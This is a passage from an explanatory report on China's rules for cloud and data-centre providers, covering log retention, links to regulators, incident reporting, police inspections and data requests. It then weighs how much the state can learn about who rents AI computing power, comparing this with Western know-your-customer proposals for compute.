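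| A survey or a yearly deadline | Fills in forms about its data centres; assesses the risks to important data | MIIT, local industry departments and sector regulators |
| A security incident | Reports it within hours | CAC's local offices; for critical infrastructure, the police and the sector regulator |
| An inspection | Admits officers, answers questions and lets them copy records | The police |
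| An investigation | Provides data and technical help | The police or state security |

Customers' own filings for websites and graded systems come on top of these.

### Six months of logs

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers to keep logs of network operations and security incidents for at least six months. It doesn't specify what the logs must contain. A cloud provider's logs would normally show which account connected, from which internet address and when. Tenants keep their own logs of the systems they run on the rented machines.

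Six months is short for some investigations. If a company rents GPUs in January and the police start investigating in September, the provider may already have deleted the connection logs. It should still have the bills, because Chinese accounting rules require companies to keep accounting vouchers for 30 years. The police could find out who paid, when and how much, but might not be able to trace the logins.

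Operators that keep no logs face the same fines as those that neglect their other duties under Article 23.

### The permanent link to MIIT

A B11 licence requires the provider to install an information-security management system and connect it to a matching system at the telecom authority. The public rules explain this requirement less than the licence's other technical conditions.

Trial rules on running these systems took effect on 7 September 2016. According to China Justice Observer, the 20 articles guide both local regulators and companies, and expressly cover cloud services. The January 2017 circular, which gave older data centres until the end of that year to meet MIIT's 2012 conditions, also covered this connection. In CBL's translation, companies that missed their deadline failed that year's licence review. The extra time suggests that many older data centres had gone years without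 a working connection.

#### What the standards cover

The technical details are in telecom industry standards, which have the prefix YD. MIIT issued two of them on 9 January 2017, eight days before the circular. One, which a seller of standards lists as *YD/T 2406-2017 English PDF*, sets out how to test the systems of data centres and internet-access companies. It refers to YD/T 2248, the technical standard for those systems. The other, listed as *YD/T 3214-2017 English PDF*, specifies the required functions, communication method and data format of the interface between a cloud company's system and the telecom authority's.

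Both are recommended standards, but a provider's system has to work with the one at the other end.

YD/T 3214 applies to cloud companies that offer services such as elastic computing, storage, or an environment for developing, deploying and running applications. Elastic computing is processing power that customers rent in variable amounts, which is how most companies rent GPUs in a cloud. MIIT's 2015 definition of cloud services doesn't list raw computation, but the standard's inclusion of elastic computing is a further sign that the ministry treats it as part of the same business.

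#### Which information crosses the interface

The 2017 circular doesn't list the data that providers must send. The best public guide is Shanghai's tender for its supervision platform, which receives the data. The tender calls for companies' access logs, active web addresses and traffic. An access log records connections to a server, typically with the addresses at each end and the time. Because the platform also holds the registrations of websites and IP addresses, officials could match an address in a log to a registered owner.

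The tender covers one city and gives no reporting intervals. But active addresses and traffic change by the hour, so a yearly report would be of little use.

#### Orders from the authorities

Under Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law, when CAC or another department finds banned information, it must require the network operator to stop transmitting it, delete it or take similar steps, and preserve the records. Article 49 requires operators that find such information themselves to take the same steps and report it.

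According to CSET's translation, an operator that ignores an order can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million in serious cases. Where the consequences are exceptionally severe, the fine is 2 million to 10 million yuan, and the authorities also suspend the business, close the site or revoke a licence. A cloud company therefore has good reason to cut off a tenant's website before discussing the matter with the tenant.

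These orders concern information that somebody publishes or transmits, so they hardly affect a private training run.

### Surveys and yearly assessments

In late 2023, MIIT also told local authorities to survey their data-centre resources. Shanghai's survey covered data centres with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2024). It had separate forms for sites in use, sites under construction, sites planned for 2021 to 2025, and edge data centres, which are usually small sites close to their users.

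The notice, dated 18 January 2024, gave companies until 26 January to return the forms by email and on stamped paper. The commission also asked which new green data centres the companies wanted to build, so the survey served planning and energy policy as much as supervision.

The threshold is low enough that even a modest AI data centre would qualify. A hundred such racks come to 250 kilowatts, and a server with eight high-end AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so around 25 servers, or 200 chips, would reach that capacity. Tenants wouldn't qualify, because the survey covered only the companies that run the buildings. In January 2026 MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources, which would give officials more current figures than the survey if the provinces carry it out.

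Joint rules from CAC, MIIT and the police ministry, in force since 20 August 2026, also require companies that handle "important data" to assess the risks to their network data every year, according to the news site 环球网. Chinese law uses the term for data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public. These companies must assess the risks again promptly if a major change could harm the data's security. They may do the assessment themselves or hire an assessor, which may not subcontract the work. The rules only encourage handlers of ordinary data to assess the risks, at least every three years.

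The State Council's regulation on network data requires handlers of important data to send a yearly report to a provincial or higher authority. The report covers, among other things, the purpose, type and quantity of the data they process. A laboratory that trained a model on detailed maps of the power grid might have to explain that use in writing, because such maps could count as important data.

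### After a security incident

Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to prepare an emergency plan and to report incidents. CAC's Measures of November 2025 added deadlines, which apply when the operator judges the incident to be at least "relatively major", the second-lowest of four grades:

- If critical information infrastructure is affected, the operator must tell the sector regulator and the police within one hour.
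- Central Party and government departments must tell their own cybersecurity office within two hours.
- Any other network operator must tell CAC's provincial office within four hours.

The operator must report the affected system, the time, type and grade of the incident, the damage so far and the measures taken. It must also include a first analysis of the cause and any clues about the attacker. After a ransomware attack, it must add the amount and payment method demanded. It must submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

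First reports will often contain guesses because four hours is very little time to understand an attack. The Measures provide for leniency if an operator had taken reasonable precautions, followed its plan and reported on time. Under Article 61, failing to report can bring the same fines as poor security. In a Q&A published by 环球网, CAC's official defended the reporting duty as international practice and pointed to similar rules in the United States, the European Union, Australia and India.

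#### A leak on a shared cloud

If an attacker breaks out of a virtual server in the Shanghai provider's cloud and copies the Chengdu hospital's records, both the provider and the hospital may have to report the incident, because they operate different networks.

If the provider isn't a critical infrastructure operator, it has four hours to notify CAC's Shanghai office. MIIT's guidelines on customer data also require it to tell the hospital at once, report to the telecom authority if the incident is serious enough, and help the hospital with its own report. The hospital has four hours from learning of the leak to notify CAC's Sichuan office. If a regulator has designated the hospital's records system as critical, the hospital must instead report to that regulator and the police within one hour.

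MIIT was collecting security reports from the telecom industry well before the Cybersecurity Law. Its 2009 measures on reporting internet security information required value-added telecom companies operating in more than one province to submit such information. MIIT had CNCERT, the national centre for responding to network emergencies, collect and analyse it. Later rules may have replaced these measures.

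### Police inspections

Until 30 September 2026, the police inspected cloud companies under provisions issued in 2018. Officers inspecting a data centre were to check whether the company had recorded the user information of everyone who placed servers with it or rented servers or virtual space from it (DigiChina's English translation, *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies*, 2018).

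New Measures replaced the provisions on 1 October. Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026) describes the main changes and lists what officers check, including user registration data and logs, graded protection, known vulnerabilities, data protection, recommendation algorithms, and whether the company cooperates with police investigations.

#### On site

Police at county level or above may carry out an on-site inspection where the operator is based. At least two officers must attend, with their police credentials and a written notice. According to Canal 26's *China endurece de manera estricta los controles sobre datos, contenido digital* (2026), they may enter business premises, data centres and offices, question the people responsible for security or data, and read and copy information related to the inspection. They may also test whether the operator's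 protections work.

Hunton reports that officers may make only one routine on-site visit a year to networks of level 3 and above and to critical infrastructure operators. Most large cloud platforms would benefit from this limit, but it covers only routine visits, so it shouldn't stop officers from returning about a particular incident.

#### From a distance

The police can also inspect over the network. They may patrol online, scan for vulnerabilities and, with three working days' notice, test how well a company reviews content. Police at the prefecture level (roughly, a large city and its surroundings) or above may also try to break in, unless the target is critical infrastructure. They must give three days' notice and may not disrupt the network. They then share what they find with CAC's office at the same level and with the sector regulator, so MIIT can learn of weaknesses that the police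 find in a cloud.

Infobae's *El régimen chino amplía la supervisión policial del ciberespacio* (2026) reports that the police may send the company an advisory letter if they find a risk that isn't yet a violation, and may call its managers in for a talk if they consider the risk substantial.

#### How much has changed

The police ministry's announcement presents the Measures partly as a way to reduce the burden on businesses. Officers must tell CAC and the sector regulator before an on-site visit, inspect jointly with them where possible, and avoid repeating one another's checks. The ministry also encourages online checks because they interrupt companies less.

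Critics see the Measures as expanding police power. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, noted that they cover data and information security as well as network security. He added that they apply to anyone who processes data or personal information, which might include a small supplier that takes payments from customers. A former Shanghai lawyer told Radio Free Asia that electronic data used to be extracted mostly in criminal cases, and asked what the limits would be for private phones and computers. UDN's *大陸網路安全新規10月實施 個人信息處理者納入監管* reports both comments.

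The criticism is stronger for individuals and small businesses than for cloud companies. The 2018 provisions already made data centres subject to inspection and let officers enter computer rooms, copy information and check remotely for vulnerabilities. For a cloud provider, the clearest additions are that the police may attempt a break-in and that they can inspect a wider range of people and organisations. A tenant with little technical infrastructure of its own may notice more change, since the police can now inspect it as a data processor.

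The ministry hasn't published figures for inspections of cloud companies under the new rules, which had been in force for only two months by early December.

### Requests from the police and state security

Unlike an inspection, which checks whether a company obeys the rules, an investigation concerns a suspect, who may be one of the company's customers. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the company to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and the state security agencies when they lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. The law doesn't define the phrase, which could cover anything from a customer's name to an engineer's help in copying a disk.

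Three other laws add to it.

Article 18 of the Anti-Terrorism Law sets the most concrete requirement, obliging telecom and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption for lawful terrorism investigations. A company that refuses faces a fine of at least 200,000 yuan. A provider that holds its customers' encryption keys can't easily claim to be unable to help.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security need data of any kind to protect national security or investigate a crime. The authorities must go through "strict approval procedures" to get it. Article 36 bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' permission. This matters to an operating partner whose American supplier receives a US court order for the data.

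The National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, is the broadest of these laws. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work in accordance with law and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request necessary help. A provider that received such a request probably couldn't tell its customer.

#### Who approves a request

None of these laws requires a judge's order. Under the police ministry's 2019 rules on electronic evidence, the head of the unit handling the case approves a request, and the police issue a written notice to obtain evidence that identifies the data they want. The provider can check and file this notice, but the approval comes from the organisation requesting the data. Some secret surveillance methods require higher-level approval, which also comes from within the police or state security.

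Chinese officials answer foreign criticism of the Intelligence Law by pointing to the words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect rights and interests. They say the law doesn't let an agency demand whatever it likes. That is a fair description of the text, but a provider has no obvious court in which to test whether a secret request was lawful, and refusing carries risks that complying does not.

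Outsiders don't know how often cloud companies receive these requests. Apple's published figures show that mainland authorities use the formal route for iCloud and usually get an answer, but none of the large Chinese cloud companies is known to publish similar figures. Only the rules for state security requests are public.

### What officials may do with the information

Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law allows CAC and the other departments to use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only to safeguard cybersecurity. Article 47 requires supervisors and their staff to keep personal information, private matters and trade secrets confidential, and forbids them to disclose or sell these or illegally give them to others. The 2018 provisions repeated both rules for the police. The police ministry says that the new Measures also require officers to keep commercial secrets and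 personal information confidential.

On paper, then, an MIIT official who learns from access logs that a start-up is expanding is not allowed to tell a competitor, and the tax office is not allowed to obtain the logs to look for unpaid tax.

The limit in Article 32 is loose. The law's definition of cybersecurity includes preventing the "illegal use" of networks, so an official could describe a search for almost any online offence as protecting cybersecurity. The article also covers only information that officials obtain while protecting cybersecurity. If the police request the same logs under Article 30 for a fraud case, they are investigating a crime, so they may use the logs as evidence.

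Enforcement is weak too. The law provides for disciplinary action against officials who use the information for other purposes, but it sets no fine for the department and doesn't require anyone to tell the company. A general article makes those who break the law liable for the harm they cause. A company could in theory sue under it, but would first have to discover the misuse.

The secrecy rule probably has more effect in practice, because officials who leak trade secrets risk criminal charges and their superiors have their own reasons to stop them.

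### MIIT's rules on customers' data

Providers also face limits on what they may do with the data on their machines. On 13 January 2025 MIIT issued a circular on protecting data-centre customers' data. China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025) summarises it in English. The detailed guidelines annexed to the circular divide the business into hosting servers, storing data and computing with data. Computing expressly includes model training and the scheduling of computing power, making this one of the few cloud rules written with AI in mind.

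A provider may not collect, store, use, process, transmit, share, publish or destroy a customer's data in any form without the customer's authorisation. A cloud company therefore needs permission to train its own model on a customer's files. Before giving the data to anyone else, it must explain the purpose, method, scope and safeguards to the customer and get permission.

The rule does not apply where "other laws and regulations provide otherwise". Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 35 of the Data Security Law do provide otherwise, so a tenant can't use the circular to stop a police request. The circular protects tenants against their provider and against outsiders who make requests without legal authority.

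#### Records of access

When a customer lets the provider's staff handle its data, the provider must give them no more access than they need and withdraw it when the permission expires. It must also keep logs of who applied for access, who approved it and what they did. Downloading data in bulk, or handling important data or personal information, needs separate internal approval. Before a risky operation, such as replacing equipment or migrating data, the provider must tell affected customers what it will do, when, why and what could go wrong, and get their authorisation.

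If a customer asks a provider to destroy data, the provider must record the destruction and may not recover the data for any reason. This could conflict with a later police request, since the provider would have only the record to hand over.

#### Hardware and training data

A provider that sells or rents out servers must keep a register of them with the brand, model, key performance figures, source and date of purchase. For a company that rents out AI servers, the register is in effect a list of its chips. The guidelines don't require the provider to send the register to MIIT, but an inspector could ask to see it. The guidelines also encourage providers to use Chinese-controlled network and data security equipment for Party and government customers.

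A provider that offers tools for managing AI training data must be able to protect customers' datasets from leaks and contamination. An attacker who contaminates a dataset with false or harmful examples can change how the finished model behaves.

#### Watching the use of computing power

Providers of storage or computing must monitor customers' use in real time, compile statistics and give early warning of abnormal use. The guidelines also require providers of computing power to act promptly when they detect abnormal use, for example by changing how they allocate capacity or by shutting the resource down.

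The guidelines don't define "abnormal". The obvious target is someone who breaks into an account to mine cryptocurrency, which shows up as heavy use at odd times. A customer that suddenly rents a thousand GPUs for a month might also be flagged, but could presumably resolve the matter by phone.

The circular leaves this monitoring to the provider. The provider must report to the telecom authority if it causes a serious incident involving customers' data, but not just because a customer uses a lot of computing power.

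## How much the state can learn about who uses computing power, and for what

Together, the licences, identity checks, logs, monitoring link and duty to help the police look like a know-your-customer regime for computing power. Banks run such regimes, and some AI researchers want cloud companies to do the same so that governments can see who is training powerful models. China already has one if licensed companies supply all rented compute, know who their customers really are, and keep records that reach the state and show how much compute each customer uses and for what. The evidence is fairly good on customers' identities but poor on how they use the compute.

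### Are all the suppliers licensed?

Large cloud providers are almost certainly licensed. An unlicensed one would risk fines and the loss of its bandwidth, and it would struggle to hide, because 1,000 AI chips draw more than a megawatt of electricity.

Official programmes give companies another reason to hold a licence. Shanghai's 2025 call for companies to join a list of recommended AI suppliers (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *关于开展 2025 年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知*) requires sellers of compute to hold a data-centre or internet-access licence and to connect their sites to the city's energy-monitoring platform. Most companies that run hubs in MIIT's compute interconnection network also need a telecom licence, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service.

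Shanghai was apparently prepared to recommend sellers that held an internet-access licence instead of a B11 licence, even though an internet-access licence doesn't cover renting out servers. There are bigger gaps elsewhere. Hongjing arguably needs no licence for its servers, which hold perhaps 6,000 chips. It is unclear whether companies that sell tokens need one, and unlicensed resellers have good reason to stay quiet.

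### Does a true name identify the customer?

Every mainland cloud account should be traceable to a real person or company, because the large providers sell only to customers who have passed an identity check. On 3 July 2026 CAC published a draft revision of its rules on internet information services that would require providers to verify users' account information dynamically, according to Mok's *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (2026). This presumably means rechecking the information after sign-up, which the police ministry's draft cybercrime law would also require. Digital Policy Alert's *Business registration requirement in Law on the Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* (2026) lists cloud infrastructure among the activities that the police draft covers.

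Real-name verification can identify the wrong person, because people borrow and share accounts. For AI oversight, the most serious gap is probably that cloud providers, unlike banks, don't have to investigate who owns a corporate customer. A group that wanted to train a model discreetly could register a new company with a real legal representative and rent the chips in its name. Investigators might trace the money later, but the company would pass the sign-up check.

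### What reaches the state without a request?

MIIT now has a national system for monitoring compute, the China Computing Power Platform, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has been building with industry since 2017. Ten provincial platforms had joined it by August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026, according to Sputnik's Chinese service, which was relaying Chinese media. That was more than three months ahead of MIIT's deadline. The ministry's order of January 2026 also covered the main compute companies, but the announcement didn't include how many of them had connected.

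Xinhua reported that the platform had collected billions of monitoring records. He Baohong, the academy's chief engineer, said officials could now establish how much compute the country has and monitor how it is running. 中国电子报 (2026), a newspaper under MIIT, described the aim as a single national ledger to help match capacity to demand. The Sputnik report also listed "industry supervision" as a use of the data.

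The published figures are all about machines. State television reported that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that only seven provinces use more than 75 percent of their data-centre racks.

Shanghai's survey of April 2025, part of a national one, asked companies about investment, capacity, rack occupancy, electricity, the number of chips and the share of chips made in China. The notice lists no items about customers.

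The operator of the national platform has more information about customers who buy through it. The platform includes an online marketplace with over 200 suppliers and more than 10,000 registered business users, whose names the operator must have. But a company can rent chips elsewhere.

Otherwise, providers keep contracts, identity papers and bills until an inspector or investigator asks for them, since the permanent link to MIIT seems to carry mainly data about connections. So the state routinely receives a good deal of information about capacity and connections, but much less about who rents the capacity.

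### How much compute, and for what?

Providers know how much compute each customer uses because they charge for it. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that standard billing already allows a provider to monitor and limit each customer's compute. MIIT's guidelines on customer data require providers to monitor this use but not to report the totals.

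It is harder to learn what customers use computing power for than who they are. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably use billing and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Providers couldn't learn what data the customer trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Chinese providers have the same kind of information, but they have no duty to classify their customers' work in this way.

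The state learns what customers use computing power for most easily when they seek subsidies. Shanghai's compute vouchers for 2026 subsidise companies that rent AI chips from unrelated suppliers to develop models. The company can apply itself, or the supplier can apply through a city platform. Either way, a city office learns that the company is renting compute for AI development. Shanghai also expects companies that rent through its public platform to have a stated need and a development plan. Shenzhen pays up to half the cost of renting compute to train large models, with a limit of 10 million yuan per applicant, according to 环球网.

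These schemes are voluntary, so the state learns more about some companies than others. A start-up short of money will describe its project in detail, but a rich company, or one with something to hide, won't apply.

Customers' own organisations may have better records of what computing power is used for than cloud providers do. In Peking University's register of AI projects, each team states whether it is training a new foundation model, adapting an existing one or building an application, and whether the work touches fields such as medicine or critical infrastructure. For a project already in service, the team must also state whether it runs on campus servers, a cloud in China or a cloud abroad. An official would learn far more about the researchers' work from this form than from their cloud provider.

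### A start-up rents 1,000 chips

Suppose a Shanghai start-up rents 1,000 AI chips, in 125 servers of eight chips each, from a licensed cloud company in the city for 60 days to train a language model. The provider bills for 1.44 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). At the prices Hongjing charged for its servers, the rent would be 12 to 20 million yuan (US$1.8 million to US$2.9 million).

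If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the cluster has a capacity of 1 EFLOPS, less than 0.05% of China's AI compute. At full capacity for 60 days, it would do about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations. Training never uses every chip fully, so the real total might be nearer 2 × 10²⁴.

| Information | How officials could get it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's stock of chips | By routine | Surveys and compute monitoring |
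| The cluster's internet traffic and addresses | By routine, at least in part | The provider's link to MIIT |
| The start-up's name and papers | On request | The provider's customer records |
| Chip-hours | On request | Bills and usage statistics |
| Logins | On request, for at least six months | The provider's logs |
| Purpose | On request, and then perhaps only a guess | The provider's knowledge of the account |
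| Model size, training data and test results | Not from the provider | The start-up itself |

Some of these rows move up the table if the start-up gives the state more information. If it applies for a voucher, the city learns what it plans to use the computing power for. If it files the cluster with the police as a level 2 system, the police learn the cluster's name and roughly what it is for.

Even with the bills, an official couldn't work out the model's size (the number of adjustable values it contains), because the start-up might have spent all 1.44 million chip-hours on one model or divided them among 40 experiments. The police could ask the start-up, which also has to cooperate because it is a network operator, but they would first need a reason to be interested in it.

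A model developer might also divide a training run between two clouds. Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang sells computing power, told 中国证券报 (2026), a financial newspaper, that fast private networks let a developer combine Jiuzhang's capacity with a competitor's, and that he thinks the customer should decide the mix. Each provider would then see only part of the training run, and Chinese rules don't require providers to combine their figures.

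### The same training run by other routes

When a start-up buys computing power through a reseller, officials have to get its name from the reseller instead of the cloud provider, and the name is missing if the reseller kept no records. The cloud provider's bill may also combine the start-up's chip-hours with those of other customers. Shanghai plans a supervision platform to collect information on trade in computing resources, which might help officials trace these resales.

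If the start-up buys the chips and runs them in its own building, no cloud provider checks its identity or keeps its bills, and it needs no telecom licence. It may still be more visible to the state than if it rented them. The 125 servers would draw about 1.25 megawatts, equal to 500 standard racks. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) required data-centre and similar companies in Shanghai to register every site above 100 standard racks on the national platform. If the start-up counts as one of these companies, its machines are registered under its own name, whereas rented chips are registered under the cloud company's. Its site would be below the 800-rack threshold at which Shanghai's energy inspectors check a compute facility against its electricity limits.

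Chinese regulators can see much less when a start-up rents computing power from a cloud abroad. Its bank would see a payment leaving the country, but a foreign provider has no link to MIIT and no duty to follow Chinese real-name rules. Renting abroad can be attractive because the United States restricts sales of its best chips to China but not access to them over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI compute. If that is roughly right, Chinese regulators have no routine view of a large part of the country's AI development.

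The start-up could instead choose the overseas branch of a Chinese cloud company, but this would hide less from the authorities because they can put pressure on the parent company at home. The draft cybercrime law would also apply to foreign companies that serve users in mainland China, but only if they break its rules and harm Chinese interests. The law wouldn't connect them to the telecom authority.

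Some newer chips can keep data encrypted while they process it, a technique known as confidential computing. If the start-up controls the keys, the provider can't read its code, training data or finished model, and has nothing readable to give the police. The provider still knows the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours. The entries in the table hardly change, because the encryption protects information that the provider wasn't collecting anyway. In a serious investigation, however, officers would have to get the keys from the start-up. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, a customer might also use the technique to prove some fact about its training run to a regulator without revealing the rest.

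### What researchers want providers to collect

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a threshold of total calculations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they bill. Providers would check the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report any customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. The threshold would change as training became more efficient, and providers would have to cooperate with each other so that customers couldn't avoid it by splitting their work. Heim and colleagues added that providers could verify what customers do and cut off those that break the rules.

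*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes worldwide controls strong enough to stop the largest training runs altogether. It also proposes adding a register of chips to the customer checks. It cites two figures common in such proposals, 10²⁵ calculations for a single training run and 10²⁰ calculations a second for a cluster.

| Proposal | Closest Chinese equivalent |
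|---|---|
| Check customers above a compute threshold | Check every customer, whatever the amount |
| Work out each customer's total compute | Providers monitor and bill for it, but needn't report it |
| Register chips | Providers list the servers they sell or rent out; surveys count chips |
| Tell training from other work | No duty |
| Report large training runs | No duty |
| Refuse customers who break AI rules | Refuse customers who won't identify themselves |

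The start-up with 1,000 chips would fall below both thresholds in the American proposals. Even at full speed, its training run would use about half of the 10²⁵ calculations set by one threshold, and its cluster would need to be a hundred times larger to reach the other. Its provider would therefore not have to report it, though in China it would still have to identify itself. The American proposals would require a provider to report a company with 100,000 chips to the government, whereas a Chinese provider would check the company's business licence, as it does for any small business.

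The American proposals have not become law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. The department published a draft rule in January 2024, and Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected the final version by the end of that year. No final rule appeared by then, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. In May 2026 King still described Chinese companies as free to rent American compute. A Chinese start-up that trains its model on an American cloud may therefore escape routine reporting to either government.

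### Rules about speech, fraud and attacks

Chinese rules collect so little about training because their drafters had other concerns. The fraud law was written to stop phone scams. The draft cybercrime law similarly aims to cut criminals off from anonymous SIM cards, bank accounts and internet infrastructure, according to Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026). The Multi-Level Protection Scheme is meant to guard against attacks and failures.

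Most of China's AI rules apply to services the public uses. Guangzhou's guide to AI filings explains that a company must file a generative AI service with CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that only connects its public service to another company's filed model must also register. These requirements don't depend on how many chips a company has, so a company that trains a huge model for its own use files nothing under them, while a chatbot provider that owns no chips may have to register. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* (2026) describes newer rules, in force since 15 July 2026, for AI products that interact with people in a human-like way. These also apply to the service, not the training run.

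The older rules still have some use in dealing with AI risk. If someone used a model to attack a power company, the police could obtain the attacker's account details, payments and logins from the cloud provider. But the Chinese rules offer little help in learning about a dangerous model before anyone uses it, which is what researchers on AI oversight want.

### The privacy objection and the official reply

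Critics say identity checks on this scale serve surveillance. Human Rights Watch has warned about the tracking of individuals across platforms, and that warning applies to cloud records too. Police don't need a judge's permission to find out who rents a server, which may hold a newspaper's archive, a lawyer's files or a small organisation's membership list.

The American proposals face a milder form of the same objection. Their supporters reply that a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone, and that a provider can count chip-hours without reading anybody's files. China's identity rules have no threshold, so a student renting one small server has to identify himself as thoroughly as a laboratory renting 1,000 chips. The state therefore collects a large amount of personal information that does not help AI safety.

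Chinese officials defend the rules partly by their purpose. Fraud victims need protection, and the draft cybercrime law lists the rights of citizens and organisations among its aims. Officials can also cite MIIT's guidelines, which forbid providers to use customers' data without permission. Their case is stronger on compute monitoring, because the surveys cover machines and electricity, and a national count of chips does not expose customers' files.

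But the guidelines restrain providers, not the police, because other laws take precedence over them. Similarly, the secrecy rule in Shanghai's 2025 compute survey forbids the companies that fill in the forms from leaking or selling the data, but does not limit what officials may do with it.

The objection would become more serious if the final cybercrime law required cloud customers to register their "scope of use", as Article 13 of the draft might. Providers would then have a name, an address and a stated purpose for every rented server. For AI oversight, the stated purpose would be useful mainly for a few very large customers, and someone would still have to check whether it was true.
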